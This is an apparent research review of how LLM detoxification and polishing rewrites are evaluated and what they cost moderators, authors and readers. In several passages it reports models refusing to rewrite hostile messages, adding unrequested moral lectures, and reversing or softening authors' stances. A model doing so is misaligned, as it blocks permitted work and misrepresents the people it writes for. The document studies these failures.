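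Park's examples fit this explanation. Annotators accepted a softened version of "waste of space" when the alternative was still an insult, but they rejected the offer to clear up a misunderstanding when the alternative had already toned down the accusation. People may tolerate some softening only when it is needed to remove an attack.

Three examples can't establish that, but it would be easy to test directly by asking annotators to choose between a narrow edit, a polite free rewrite and a free rewrite that stays angry. The faithful rewrite of the bike lane comment is of the last kind, because it changes the whole clause around "morons" but doesn't add politeness.

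## Why do automatic scores miss these failures?

Judging rewrites by hand is slow. Park needed 1,860 human judgements to compare two versions of 60 texts, and a developer choosing between models may have thousands of rewrites to grade. Most studies therefore rely on automatic scores, which estimate whether a rewrite is non-toxic, fluent and close in meaning to the original. A rewrite can score well on all three and still contain a lecture to the author or reverse the author's stance.

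### How a rewrite gets its score

TextDetox 2025, a competition in which teams detoxified 600 sentences in each of 15 languages, used a typical scoring method. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, each of which uses the original, the system's rewrite and a human rewrite called the reference.

1. **Toxicity.** A classifier estimates how likely each text is to be toxic. A rewrite that looks more toxic than the original scores 0, and one that looks less toxic than the reference scores 1.
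2. **Similarity.** An embedding model called LaBSE turns each text into a list of numbers. The score is a weighted average of how closely the rewrite's list matches the original's and the reference's.
3. **Fluency.** XCOMET-lite, a model built for grading translations, rates the rewrite against both other texts.
4. **Joint score.** The program multiplies the three scores for each sentence and averages the results.

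The formula is J = (1/n) × Σ (TOX × SIM × FL), where n is the number of sentences and the scores for toxicity (TOX), similarity (SIM) and fluency (FL) each run from 0 to 1. A rewrite that scores 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90 respectively gets about 0.73.

When studies multiply the measures together, a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. Other studies use a weighted sum, so a large drop in toxicity can make up for lost meaning unless the researchers also set a minimum for similarity.

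Across the nine languages with training data, the human references averaged 0.854 and the best system averaged 0.685. The references scored higher partly because the formula compares them with themselves.

### How well the scores agree with people

The 2025 formula replaced an older one that agreed poorly with human ratings. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) compared both formulas with native speakers' ratings of 16,600 rewrites that 20 systems produced in nine languages for the 2024 competition. The older formula measured fluency by counting the short runs of letters that a rewrite shared with the human reference. In five languages, including English, that count barely correlated with the fluency ratings.

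The older joint score had the weakest correlation with the human ratings in all nine languages. The new combination had the strongest in five, and a simpler version without a separate similarity score had the strongest in the other four, including English. But in five of the nine languages, similarity to the original alone matched people's ratings of meaning better than the new mixture of similarity to the original and similarity to the reference.

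After the competition, the organizers used an LLM judge to regrade 100 sentences per language. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on 12,279 human-rated pairs of texts to decide whether the two texts mean the same thing and which is more toxic. In most languages, its judgments matched people's better than those of the other models they tried.

None of the models tested as fluency judges was usable. Without training, no model's scores reached a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings. Training didn't help, because 92% of the training examples were labeled "fluent" and the models learned to give that answer every time. So the second ranking multiplied the judge's two scores by XCOMET-lite's fluency score, according to the formula in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025*.

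The two rankings sometimes disagreed sharply. The table gives English results for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and for MetaDetox, a competing system that had DeepSeek write several versions and picked one.

| Rewrites | Similarity score | Judge's score for meaning | Joint score, automatic | Joint score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.768 | 0.995 | 0.688 | 0.893 |
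| MetaDetox | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.742 | 0.893 |
| Human references | 0.928 | 0.960 | 0.822 | 0.846 |
| Unchanged copy | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.353 | 0.370 |

o3-mini came 12th of 20 systems on the automatic score but tied for first under the judge. Its similarity score was the second lowest of the 20, while the judge found that nearly all its rewrites kept the meaning. If the judge is right, the similarity score mostly penalized harmless rewording. If the judge is too lenient, it missed real changes. Settling this would take human ratings of the same rewrites.

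The judge gave the human references in Hebrew an oddly low score for meaning, 0.58, well below its scores for many of the systems. Dementieva and colleagues had compared the judge with people in nine languages, but not in Hebrew.

The judge did correct one absurd result, however. In Arabic, an unchanged copy of the toxic text got an automatic score of 0.564, higher than o3-mini's 0.498. Copies beat o3-mini on the automatic score in six of the 15 languages. A copy is as fluent as its original and has the same meaning, and the classifier apparently wasn't confident that many of the Arabic originals were toxic. With the judge's scores, copies beat o3-mini only in Tatar.

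A score that agrees better with human ratings may still miss moralizing or over-editing, because the native speakers rated only fluency, whether the meaning was the same, and which text was more toxic. A metric could match all their ratings and still give a high score to a rewrite that adds a needless lecture.

### What a high score can hide

A lecture is usually polite and grammatical, so it scores well on toxicity and fluency, and only similarity is likely to fall. Suppose the faithful rewrite of the bike lane comment scores 1 for toxicity, 0.85 for similarity and 0.90 for fluency, which multiply to a joint score of 0.765. Adding the reminder that "councillors are people too" might lower similarity to 0.80 and raise fluency to 0.92, for a joint score of 0.736. If one rewrite in ten had such a reminder, the system's average joint score would fall by only 0.003.

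Added courtesy can raise a score because classifiers often rate a courteous sentence as less toxic than a blunt one. The TextDetox formula limits this by giving no extra credit once the rewrite looks less toxic than the reference. But the references may be courteous themselves, since the annotators' task was titled "Rewrite text in a polite way". A score without that cap on credit, like the one Park used, can keep rising as the rewrite gets more polite.

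Stance reversal is harder still to detect by comparing words. The original comment was "This bike lane plan is idiotic and the council are morons for passing it." Here are a faithful rewrite and a reversed one:

- This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it.
- This bike lane plan is clever and the council were right to pass it.

Each rewrite keeps the same nine of the original's 14 words in the same order, so a score based on word overlap with the original can't distinguish them.

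Scores based on meaning also have trouble, though they should do better. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) showed this with a deliberately difficult test in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. They took toxic sentences from *ParaDetox* and wrote two rewrites of each. One kept the content but changed much of the wording. The other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a deliberate error, such as a swapped or missing detail. Three people rated how well each of the 50 rewrites preserved the content.

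The table shows how strongly those ratings correlated with several metrics that compare the rewrite with the original. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means the metric tended to give higher scores to the rewrites people rated worse.

| Metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, which counts shared word sequences | −0.45 |
| Similarity of LaBSE's lists of numbers | −0.13 |
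| BERTScore, which compares words in context | −0.07 |
| BLEURT, a trained similarity metric | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted to rate the content from 1 to 5 | 0.72 |

The values for LaBSE and BERTScore were statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matters because TextDetox 2025 measures similarity with LaBSE, and Park used BERTScore.

Everyday rewrites won't be this difficult. On ordinary system output from other rewriting tasks, BERTScore's average correlation was 0.69, slightly above Llama's 0.64. Pauli and colleagues suggest that successful rewrites in those collections happened to resemble their originals, so a metric that rewards resemblance looked better than it was. In detoxification, a faithful rewrite often doesn't resemble its original, because it may need to replace a whole clause.

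Their solution, used in the Llama prompt, is to tell the metric which change of style was requested, so that it can ignore differences that result from that change. They also built a method that needs less computation, in which a small model estimates how probable each word of the rewrite would be under three instructions: change the style, paraphrase, or repeat the sentence. The method keeps the highest of the three probabilities for each word, then averages the logarithms of these values across the rewrite. A word that is improbable under all three instructions probably changes the content.

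The larger version of this method reached a correlation of 0.49 on the toxic sentences. Both approaches can still miss over-politeness. If the requested style is "polite", the metric may well give a good score to courtesy that the author never expressed.

Comparing a rewrite with a human reference causes the opposite error. If the reference says "The council made a terrible decision on this bike lane plan", the faithful rewrite above loses points because it shares only some of the reference's wording, although both are good. In the test by Pauli and colleagues, BLEU did just as badly when comparing the rewrite with a reference as with the original.

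### How the weights can decide the winner

When a study combines toxicity and similarity in a weighted sum, the choice of weight can determine which kind of rewriting looks better. Park tested this on the 30 HateXplain texts from the comparison of span-guided and free rewriting. The score is

Q = λ × toxicity reduction + (1 − λ) × similarity,

where λ is the weight on toxicity, from 0 to 1. Toxicity reduction is the fall in the toxicity score from Perspective API, an automatic classifier. On average, span-guided rewrites scored 0.424 for toxicity reduction and 0.911 for similarity, while free rewrites scored 0.527 and 0.862.

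1. The span-guided average is 0.424λ + 0.911(1 − λ), or 0.911 − 0.487λ.
2. The free average is 0.527λ + 0.862(1 − λ), or 0.862 − 0.335λ.
3. They are equal when 0.049 = 0.152λ, so λ is about 0.32.

Span-guided rewriting has the higher average below that weight, and free rewriting has the higher average above it. For the same set of rewrites, span-guided rewriting averages 0.814 and free rewriting 0.795 at a weight of 0.2, but at 0.6 the averages are 0.619 and 0.661.

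Even with equal weights of 0.5, toxicity reduction counts about twice as much as similarity in comparing the two methods, because their averages differ by 0.103 on toxicity reduction but only 0.049 on similarity.

Park also counted which version won each text as the weight changed.

| Weight on toxicity (λ) | Texts won by span-guided rewriting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% |
| 0.2 | 70.0% |
| 0.4 | 43.3% |
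| 0.6 | 30.0% |
| 0.8 | 26.7% |
| 1 | 23.3% |

A researcher could therefore report a clear win for either method from the same rewrites by changing the weight. Park used 0.6 for the main comparison but doesn't claim that this or any other weight represents human preferences. At that weight, free rewriting also won on most of a separate set of 300 texts with all five models Park tested. That makes the pattern more general, but it still depends on the same two metrics and weight.

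The sum can miss a reversal of meaning in a single text, as when "dumb comment" became "thoughtful comment". The reversed version keeps eight of the original's nine words and removes the insult, so it should score well on both parts of the sum. The free version, which most people preferred, shares almost no words with the original.

### Do language models judge more like people?

In June 2026, Park also gave all 60 pairs to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked essentially the same question the human annotators had answered. Park showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge's choice changed with the order. Both judges preferred free rewriting overall, as people did. GPT-4o chose it for 42 texts and the span-guided version for five, with 13 ties.

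But neither judge's preferences differed between strong and mild texts the way people's did. Among texts with a clear human winner, people preferred the span-guided version 48 percentage points more often for strong texts than for mild ones. The corresponding difference was 2 points for GPT-4o and −3 for GPT-4o-mini.

The judges weren't good at predicting people's preferences on individual texts either. Where both the judge and the people had a clear preference, GPT-4o agreed with the people on 67% of texts and GPT-4o-mini on 69%. Always answering "free" would have matched 72% of the texts where people had a clear preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for GPT-4o-mini.

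So a judge can choose the same overall winner as people do and still be nearly useless for deciding which rewrite of a particular comment to publish. Both models were old by June 2026, and 60 texts is a small test, so a newer judge might do better, but someone would still need to check it on individual texts.

### Checks aimed at each failure

Since the usual scores aren't designed to find these failures, a more direct approach is to test for each one separately.

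For stance drift, a developer can run a stance classifier on the original and the rewrite and flag any large difference. The developer should first measure how much faithful human rewrites change the classifier's score. The word "morons" is strong evidence that the author opposes the plan, so removing it may look like a change of opinion even when the rewrite is equally critical.

An entailment test checks whether one text must be true if another is. Running it in both directions can reveal softening. If the original calls a plan terrible and the rewrite says it has weak points, the original implies the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't imply the original. If the rewrite adds an unsupported claim, the test fails in the other direction, because the original doesn't imply the addition. But even a faithful rewrite won't imply the original's insult that the councillors are morons, so the test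 needs to exclude it.

The share of words changed is easy to compute and can warn of over-editing. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also includes a measure of structural change, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's. Neither measure is enough alone, since the faithful and reversed bike lane rewrites change the same five original words.

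A tone label can catch added courtesy and lost anger if it has a separate category for each. For TextDetox 2025, the French team had Qwen2.5-72B label 600 human rewrites, and it put 61.6% under "slight change in tone" and 24.3% under "reduced emotional intensity". Dementieva and colleagues took this as a sign that the content was largely preserved, but for an angry complaint, reduced intensity could be the failure. Each rewrite also gets only one label, so the scale can't record a change of tone and a change of content separately.

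A detector for added commentary can look for advice, apologies and disclaimers that weren't in the original. It could also flag any sentence that doesn't correspond to anything the author wrote, which would catch many lectures without having to recognize moral language.

Finally, people can rate residual harm and over-editing separately instead of choosing one overall winner. Park recommends checking span-guided rewrites for remaining attacks and reversed opinions, and free rewrites for excessive changes. Checking every rewrite for all three problems would be safer, because free rewrites also reverse opinions.

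These checks have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Check | Comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Stance classifier before and after | Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their score on human-written Twitter posts but not on detoxified rewrites. |
| Entailment in both directions | A proposal. Neither Protasov and colleagues nor Pauli and colleagues included it in their comparisons. |
| Share of words changed | The count is exact, but it was a poor guide to meaning in El-Haj's Arabic data. |
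| Tone label | Wang and colleagues' classifier may mistake strong emotion for toxicity. Dementieva and colleagues report no human check of the French labels. |
| Detector for added commentary | Im and colleagues checked Phi-4's verdicts against two people's, with fairly good agreement. |
| Separate ratings of residual harm and over-editing | Park proposes the procedure but hasn't tested it. |

Only a few automatic metrics for style transfer had been validated in experiments with people, according to a 2023 review cited in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written Russian.

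### Using a model to sort the errors

A developer can ask a language model to read bad outputs and describe what went wrong, instead of building a separate detector for each kind of failure. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) tested this on several tasks, including detoxification, in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*. For each bad output, the model also receives the request and a correct answer, and names the most important problem. It then goes through its descriptions one at a time, adding each to an existing group of errors or starting a new one.

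GPT-4o's explanations of 36 faulty detoxification outputs matched the human annotator's in 77.8% of cases, compared with 61% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the explanations matched. The 77.8% is somewhat uncertain because strong commercial models, including Claude, agreed with a person's decisions 85% to 90% of the time in a separate check of 50 explanations.

GPT-4o's report for detoxification listed these main groups:

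| Error | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Toxicity remains | 12 |
| Wrong language | 6 |
| Meaning changed | 5 |
| Added commentary | 4 |
| Refusal | 2 |

This report separates commentary from refusals and changes of meaning, which the joint score does not do. GPT-4o also identified one output as an "admonishing response" instead of a rewrite, a kind of lecture that a toxicity classifier would pass as non-toxic.

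GPT-4o was less reliable on other examples. When one model added a comment after its rewrite, GPT-4o flagged new assumptions in the text but missed the comment. When another refused for safety reasons, GPT-4o reported only that the model hadn't refined the sentence. GPT-4o's groups also matched the annotator's only moderately, with an agreement score of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The counts don't show how common each error is, because the annotators skipped outputs with several problems and limited how many examples of the same problem they included. Some of the outputs also came from very small models, which may explain why so many were still toxic or in the wrong language.

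A bigger limitation is that the method examines only outputs that an earlier automatic score marked as bad. If a polite lecture or a softened opinion scores well, the model never receives it. A developer looking for these failures should also give the model a random sample of the rewrites that passed.

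## What do such rewrites cost moderators, authors and readers?

Turning an insulting comment into a courteous one spares readers the insult, but it removes wording that moderators use to find users who harass others and that support staff use to spot urgent complaints. The rewrite may also misrepresent authors and lead readers to trust them more than their own words would justify.

### How a hostile sender disappears

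Zhimei Chen and Mu Chen measured the harm to moderators in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*. They used 33,841 English messages from existing datasets that people had rated for toxicity, politeness, distress and other qualities. The toxicity ratings came from Civil Comments. Four open models, three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B, then polished messages from each dataset. The main prompt was a request an ordinary user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

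A small language model called RoBERTa-large served as the reader. Chen and Chen trained it to predict the human ratings from unpolished messages, then had it score the originals and the polished versions. Retention is the share of its ability to rank the senders that survives polishing. For toxicity and Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation is short:

1. On the originals, the reader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.830 with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.
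2. On the polished versions, the correlation was 0.345.
3. Retention is 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%.

The table gives retention for two of the models and for back-translation, the control that translates a message into German and back. The last column shows the average loss, in percentage points, for each 10% of the words and word pieces that a rewrite changes.

| Quality | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation | Loss per 10% changed |
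|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 94% | 42% | 92% | 9.7 |
| Politeness | 97% | 67% | 89% | 7.8 |
| Emotion intensity | 98% | 93% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Distress | 101% | 86% | 98% | 2.1 |
| Empathy | 105% | 95% | 100% | under 1 |
| Irony | 101% | 101% | 97% | under 1 |
| Sentiment | 100% | 100% | 99% | under 1 |
| Topic | 99% | 98% | 98% | under 1 |

The values above 100% are within the margin of error. Back-translation kept at least 89% of every signal.

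The losses in the last column are rough estimates from a straight line fitted to 14 combinations of model and request. Llama changed 36% of the text on average and lost 58 points of toxicity retention, compared with a predicted loss of about 35. Back-translation changed 21% and lost 8 points, compared with a predicted loss of about 20. The loss evidently depends on what a model changes as well as how much.

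Llama mostly removed the features that make a message sound hostile. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, repeated punctuation from 84%, and intensifiers from 65%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Profanity alone had a correlation of 0.46 with the human toxicity ratings, so deleting it discards a lot of information about the sender.

Detoxifiers are also meant to delete profanity, so low retention of the toxicity signal isn't necessarily a fault. The result for emotion is more reassuring, because the reader could still rank messages by strength of emotion almost as well after Llama polished them as before. This suggests that polishing can hide hostility while leaving it clear who is upset, although the emotion ratings covered tweets and the toxicity ratings covered news comments.

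The loss was greatest for the messages moderators most need to find. Polishing lowered the reader's score by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of messages, but only 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Chen and Chen compare this to an audio compressor, which turns down the loud parts of a recording. Below a certain level of toxicity, a message that scored one unit higher than another before polishing scored 0.59 units higher afterwards. Above that level, the difference after polishing was only 0.06 units.

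In one pair of comments, human raters scored the toxicity of a mildly dismissive comment at 0.17 and an openly hostile one at 0.89. The reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama polished both, the reader scored them 0.04 and 0.01, so the hostile author now seemed less toxic than the dismissive one. Among other changes, Llama replaced "some drunk moron will start another one soon" with "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

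### Can a moderator learn to see through it?

A moderator who reads enough polished messages might learn that "I must respectfully disagree" often comes from someone who is furious. To test this, Chen and Chen retrained the reader on messages that Llama had polished, paired with the ratings of the originals. The correlation for toxicity rose from 0.345 to 0.533, which recovered 39% of the 0.485 lost to polishing.

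Much of the rest probably can't be recovered, because Llama often turned very different messages into nearly the same text. If "You're a moron" and "I'm not sure that's right" both become "I disagree", readers can't learn to tell which one the author wrote.

Disclosing that a model had polished the message helped even less. Qwen3-14B, used as a second reader without special training, produced scores that correlated with the toxicity ratings at 0.52 on the originals and 0.19 on Llama's versions. When the prompt disclosed the polishing and asked about the original writer's feelings, the correlation rose only to 0.21. So a "polished with AI" label would be honest, but it wouldn't restore moderators' ability to judge how toxic the original was.

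Chen and Chen then simulated a moderator who ranks senders by toxicity to find the most hostile tenth. Half the senders, chosen at random, had polished their messages with Llama. The moderator found 73% of the truly hostile senders who had written unaided, but only 6% of those who had used Llama.

A platform that tracked only an overall score could miss nearly every hostile user who uses a writing assistant and see hardly any change in that score. When half the senders polished their messages, NDCG, a common measure that gives the most credit for getting the top of a ranking right, fell only from 0.89 to 0.85.

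Moderators make decisions about people as well as messages. Even when a polished message no longer hurts anyone and perhaps needs no action itself, they may need to know that the user is working up to a threat, or that a string of oddly formal replies to one person comes from somebody who hates them.

The harm depends on who has the original message. Roblox rewrites a message after the player sends it and still counts the swearing as a violation, so the company keeps the evidence. When authors use a chatbot to polish a comment before posting it on a forum, the moderators never receive the original.

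The 42% retention figure leaves out the 7.5% of toxicity messages that Llama declined to polish, nearly all of which were very hostile. If a system had delivered the refusals in place of these messages, retention would have been 31%. Chen and Chen conclude that the most extreme senders are "silenced". That would be true of a filter that posts only what the model returns, but it seems too strong for a writing assistant, because the author can still send the original, and the moderator will then find it easily.

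Asking a model to keep the original tone doesn't reliably work. Qwen3-14B complied by leaving the text almost unchanged, and Llama mostly failed to comply. Llama's toxicity retention still improved, and its politeness retention rose from 67% to 74%, but its distress retention fell from 86% to 82%.

The alarming figures all come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Qwen3-14B kept 94% of the toxicity signal under the same request, and nobody has run this test on the large commercial models that most people use. Models also stood in for the readers, so human moderators might do better or worse. On some forums, the share of senders who polish their text with AI is still far below half. Chen and Chen cite estimates that about 38% of posts on Medium and Quora show signs of AI assistance, compared with under 3% on Reddit.

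### How a rewrite changes the person readers imagine

The cost to authors is harder to see, because an author rarely learns what strangers concluded from a comment. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked the strangers. Their main study, in the summer of 2025, had five steps:

1. Each of 1,501 UK adults considered three political propositions, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. For each one, they rated their agreement, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
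2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and wrote its own version.
3. The writer edited this version until it reflected their opinion.
4. The writer chose which version they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone.
5. A separate group of 10,017 people read the paragraphs and rated them and their writers on 29 qualities. Nobody told them that AI might be involved.

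This was ordinary writing help rather than detoxification, and few of the participants had any reason to be abusive. But the design tests whether authors catch a model's changes when they have a chance to correct them, which most detoxification studies don't test.

Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions, usually by a few words. They preferred the AI version to their own paragraph 63% of the time, and just over half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

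The table shows how the AI version changed readers' impressions, in points on a 100-point scale. Röttger and colleagues left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, because those AI versions would probably never reach a reader.

| How the writer or text seemed | Change |
|---|---|
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Open to changing their views | −0.8 |
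| Informative | +23.4 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

Readers also thought the same writers were better educated and richer when AI had helped them. All three models changed impressions by about the same amount on average, so switching between them wouldn't have helped much.

Röttger and colleagues asked writers some of the same questions about themselves that readers had answered about them. The readers' impressions matched the writers' answers less well when AI had helped with the text, even though many of the writers believed the AI versions conveyed their thoughts better.

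A detoxifier would probably make a furious comment milder, which is the opposite of the drift towards extremity. Both changes could have the same cause if models pull everyone towards the same assured and pleasant style. Writers who originally seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6. The bike lane commenter already sounds certain, so a model could remove much more anger than it could add certainty. The changes in anger and friendliness therefore seem more relevant to toxic comments than the change in stance.

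The changes were also smaller when the author supplied more text. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the author's agreement rating, 6.0 when it had to "improve" a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one. A detoxifier always has the full text, so its effects may be closer to the lower figures.

### Warnings, an instruction and a filter

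Writers generally objected to appearing more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average, compared with 81 for appearing clearer. Yet they approved paragraphs that made them appear both clearer and more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 669 new writers, some of whom saw a warning before they edited the AI version and again before they chose a version. One warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred.

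The next study, with 769 writers, tried to correct the models instead. In one condition, the prompt included an extra 113 words explaining the problem and telling the model not to distort the writer's position. AI help made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without this instruction and 6.2 points more extreme with it, which isn't a statistically reliable improvement. The shifts were larger than in the main study because every model worked from a list of reasons, without the writer's own paragraph.

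Reranking worked better. Instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction, the researchers had it write ten versions and picked the one that seemed closest to the author's position:

1. A version of GPT-4.1, trained on readers' ratings from the main study, predicted what position readers would see in each of the ten paragraphs, from 0 to 100.
2. A second version predicted, from the author's list of reasons, what position readers would have seen in the author's own paragraph.
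3. For each candidate, the program compared how far the two predictions were from the neutral midpoint of 50.
4. It multiplied the difference by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme than the author, or by 0.448 if it was more moderate, and chose the candidate with the smallest result.

The weights reflect the shares of writers who objected to each kind of change. Suppose the author's own paragraph would score 70. A candidate at 74 is 4 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 0.688 × 4 = 2.75. A candidate at 64 is 6 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 0.448 × 6 = 2.69, so the program would choose it even though it is further from the author's position. That bias suits a tool that tends to exaggerate, but it could make a detoxifier that already softens opinions soften them further.

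Reranking reduced the shift from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The paragraphs it chose made writers seem less confident and less clear, two qualities writers had liked in the uncorrected versions. Readers seem to form these impressions together, since people who seemed extreme to them also tended to seem confident. A company that judges its writing assistant by how often users accept its text would have a commercial reason not to correct the shift.

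### What changes for readers

The new impressions affect how readers behave. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, 802 people read paragraphs from the main study and decided how much of 20 pence to give each author. They believed the author would receive three times the gift and could return some of it, so a larger gift showed more trust. On average, they gave 1.56 pence more to authors who had used AI. The difference was 0.58 pence for paragraphs where AI had changed readers' impressions least and 2.49 pence where it had changed them most.

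Persuasion followed the same pattern among 7,996 other readers. The AI versions moved readers' opinions by 1.41 points more than the human versions did. The difference was 2.87 points for the paragraphs that AI had changed most, and was not significant for those it had changed least. This doesn't prove that distortion causes trust or persuasion, because AI changed impressions most when the human paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is also easier to improve on.

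If these results carry over to toxic comments, a polite rewrite could make readers think better of a hostile author than the original would. That is bad for a reader deciding whether to meet a stranger or join their group, but it may be good for the conversation.

The first large test of rewriting in live conversations found that it can help. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws. In some of the conversations, one partner used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model. On every other turn, the assistant offered that partner three rewrites of their message before it was sent. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged their right to hold it, and one was more polite. The sender could choose any of the rewrites, edit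 them or keep the original.

People accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 offers. The benefits went mostly to their conversation partners, who rated the conversation's quality about 4 percentage points higher than people in conversations without the assistant. Partners also became about 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents in general, or about 6 points in conversations that ran to full length. Neither side changed its views on guns any more than people did without the assistant. Argyle and colleagues found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

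They also report that the assistant preserved the content, but they tested this by checking that the messages stayed on the same topics. A rewrite that praised the bike lane plan could still pass that test if the original condemned it. The accepted versions contained more hedges and expressions of agreement than the originals, which probably softened the authors' positions somewhat.

In a later trial, the effect depended on the type of suggestion. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, had 711 Americans discuss divisive topics in small groups and let them switch groups after each of four rounds. GPT-4o suggested messages to some of them. One version of the assistant firmly defended the user's position, while another also acknowledged the views of others in the group.

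With the second assistant, people sorted themselves less by opinion. The correlation between the views of people in the same group fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1. The firm assistant made no significant difference to this correlation, and a standing instruction to be cooperative and look for common ground didn't either. Huq and colleagues tested the instruction in a separate experiment in May 2026, so that comparison is less secure.

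Participants in this trial used GPT-4o's suggestions for 37% to 45% of their messages and sent 96.3% of those unchanged. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions from each person's survey answer instead of revising a draft. Discussions may therefore have become more pleasant partly because people sent concessions they wouldn't have thought of making.

Readers don't always like comments written with AI help. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans in discussion groups of five, with one of four AI writing aids or none. Every aid made comments longer and increased the number of dislikes. Participants suspected 14% of the others of using AI when no aid was available, and 38% to 44% when one was. Some participants described the comments as robotic or generic.

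Platforms may be noticing the same reaction. In July 2026, LinkedIn was testing a way for users to report posts that seem like "AI slop" and was removing some of its own AI writing features (Bell, 2026, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*).

None of these three discussion trials focused on rewriting abusive messages. Argyle and colleagues offered new versions whatever the tone of the message, and the other two used assistants that could write for people who had nothing rude to say. The gains may be larger when the original is an insult, because the rewrite spares the other person more. But it also has to change more, and the author may be less willing to accept it.

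### Suggestion or covert censorship?

In those trials, authors decided what to send. A platform can also rewrite a comment without asking its author, and critics can reasonably call this covert censorship if nobody is told. Authors can notice a deletion and object to it, but they may never look again at a comment that the platform has replaced with a fluent sentence, and readers have no reason to suspect the change.

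Rewriting posts secretly also hides mistakes. If a filter mistakes a harmless word for a swear word and replaces it with hash marks, the error is obvious to everyone in the chat, but a smooth replacement may go unnoticed. If a model softens one side of a debate more than the other, the platform would favor a side without having adopted a rule to do so, and the shift could spread as people respond to one another's altered posts.

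In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) repeat the 2020 position of their organization, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that automated moderation should be highly transparent. They are writing about moderation in general, but transparency matters even more for rewriting, because readers can't tell from the text that it was changed.

The strongest defense of automatic rewriting is that blocking the message may be worse. In Roblox's example, a player swears while warning a friend about a monster behind them. The old filter showed the friend only hash marks. A rewrite delivers the warning, so the player can say more than before.

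Likewise, if a forum would otherwise delete the bike lane comment because of "morons", publishing a faithful rewrite lets the author criticize the council. If the forum's rules allow the word, the author loses their original wording and gains nothing from the rewrite. The charge of censorship is therefore most serious when a platform rewrites comments it would otherwise have published.

Roblox avoids the worst of this because it limits rewriting to profanity, tells everyone in the chat, and shows the sender which language broke the rules. But its announcement doesn't mention letting the sender approve or reject the new wording before others see it. The company admits that "we won't always rephrase things perfectly" and promises more user controls without describing them. Asking for approval would probably make chat too slow for a fast game. A button to withdraw a bad rewrite afterwards wouldn't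 slow players down.

Roblox also has little evidence so far that rewriting improves behavior. It reports that an earlier system of warnings and time-outs reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%, but gives no such figures for rewriting.

Readers can also use a model to rewrite what they read. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes The Politer, a demonstration tool built with Claude. A user gives it a thread from a site such as X or Bluesky, and it removes the insults and compiles the best version of each argument into a neutral report. The people who wrote the posts have no say in this, but their posts stay unchanged, and the reader knows that a tool was used. The report may still make their arguments look better than they were, and someone who learns about the other side only from such reports could get a wrong idea of what its supporters actually say.

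In most comment sections, a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter, so suggesting a rewrite seems clearly better than silently replacing the text. But requiring the author's approval is weaker protection than it looks. People turned down a third of the suggestions in the gun-law conversations, so they do reject text they dislike, but they seldom edit text they have decided to use. They edited 23% of paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues and 3.7% of adopted messages in the trial by Huq and colleagues. An author would presumably notice a rewrite that praises the council, but many would miss one that changes "should never have passed it" to "should have thought harder before passing it".

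An author's consent to a rewrite also means less if the platform will block the original. The author may then accept a softened version of their opinion just to get the comment published.

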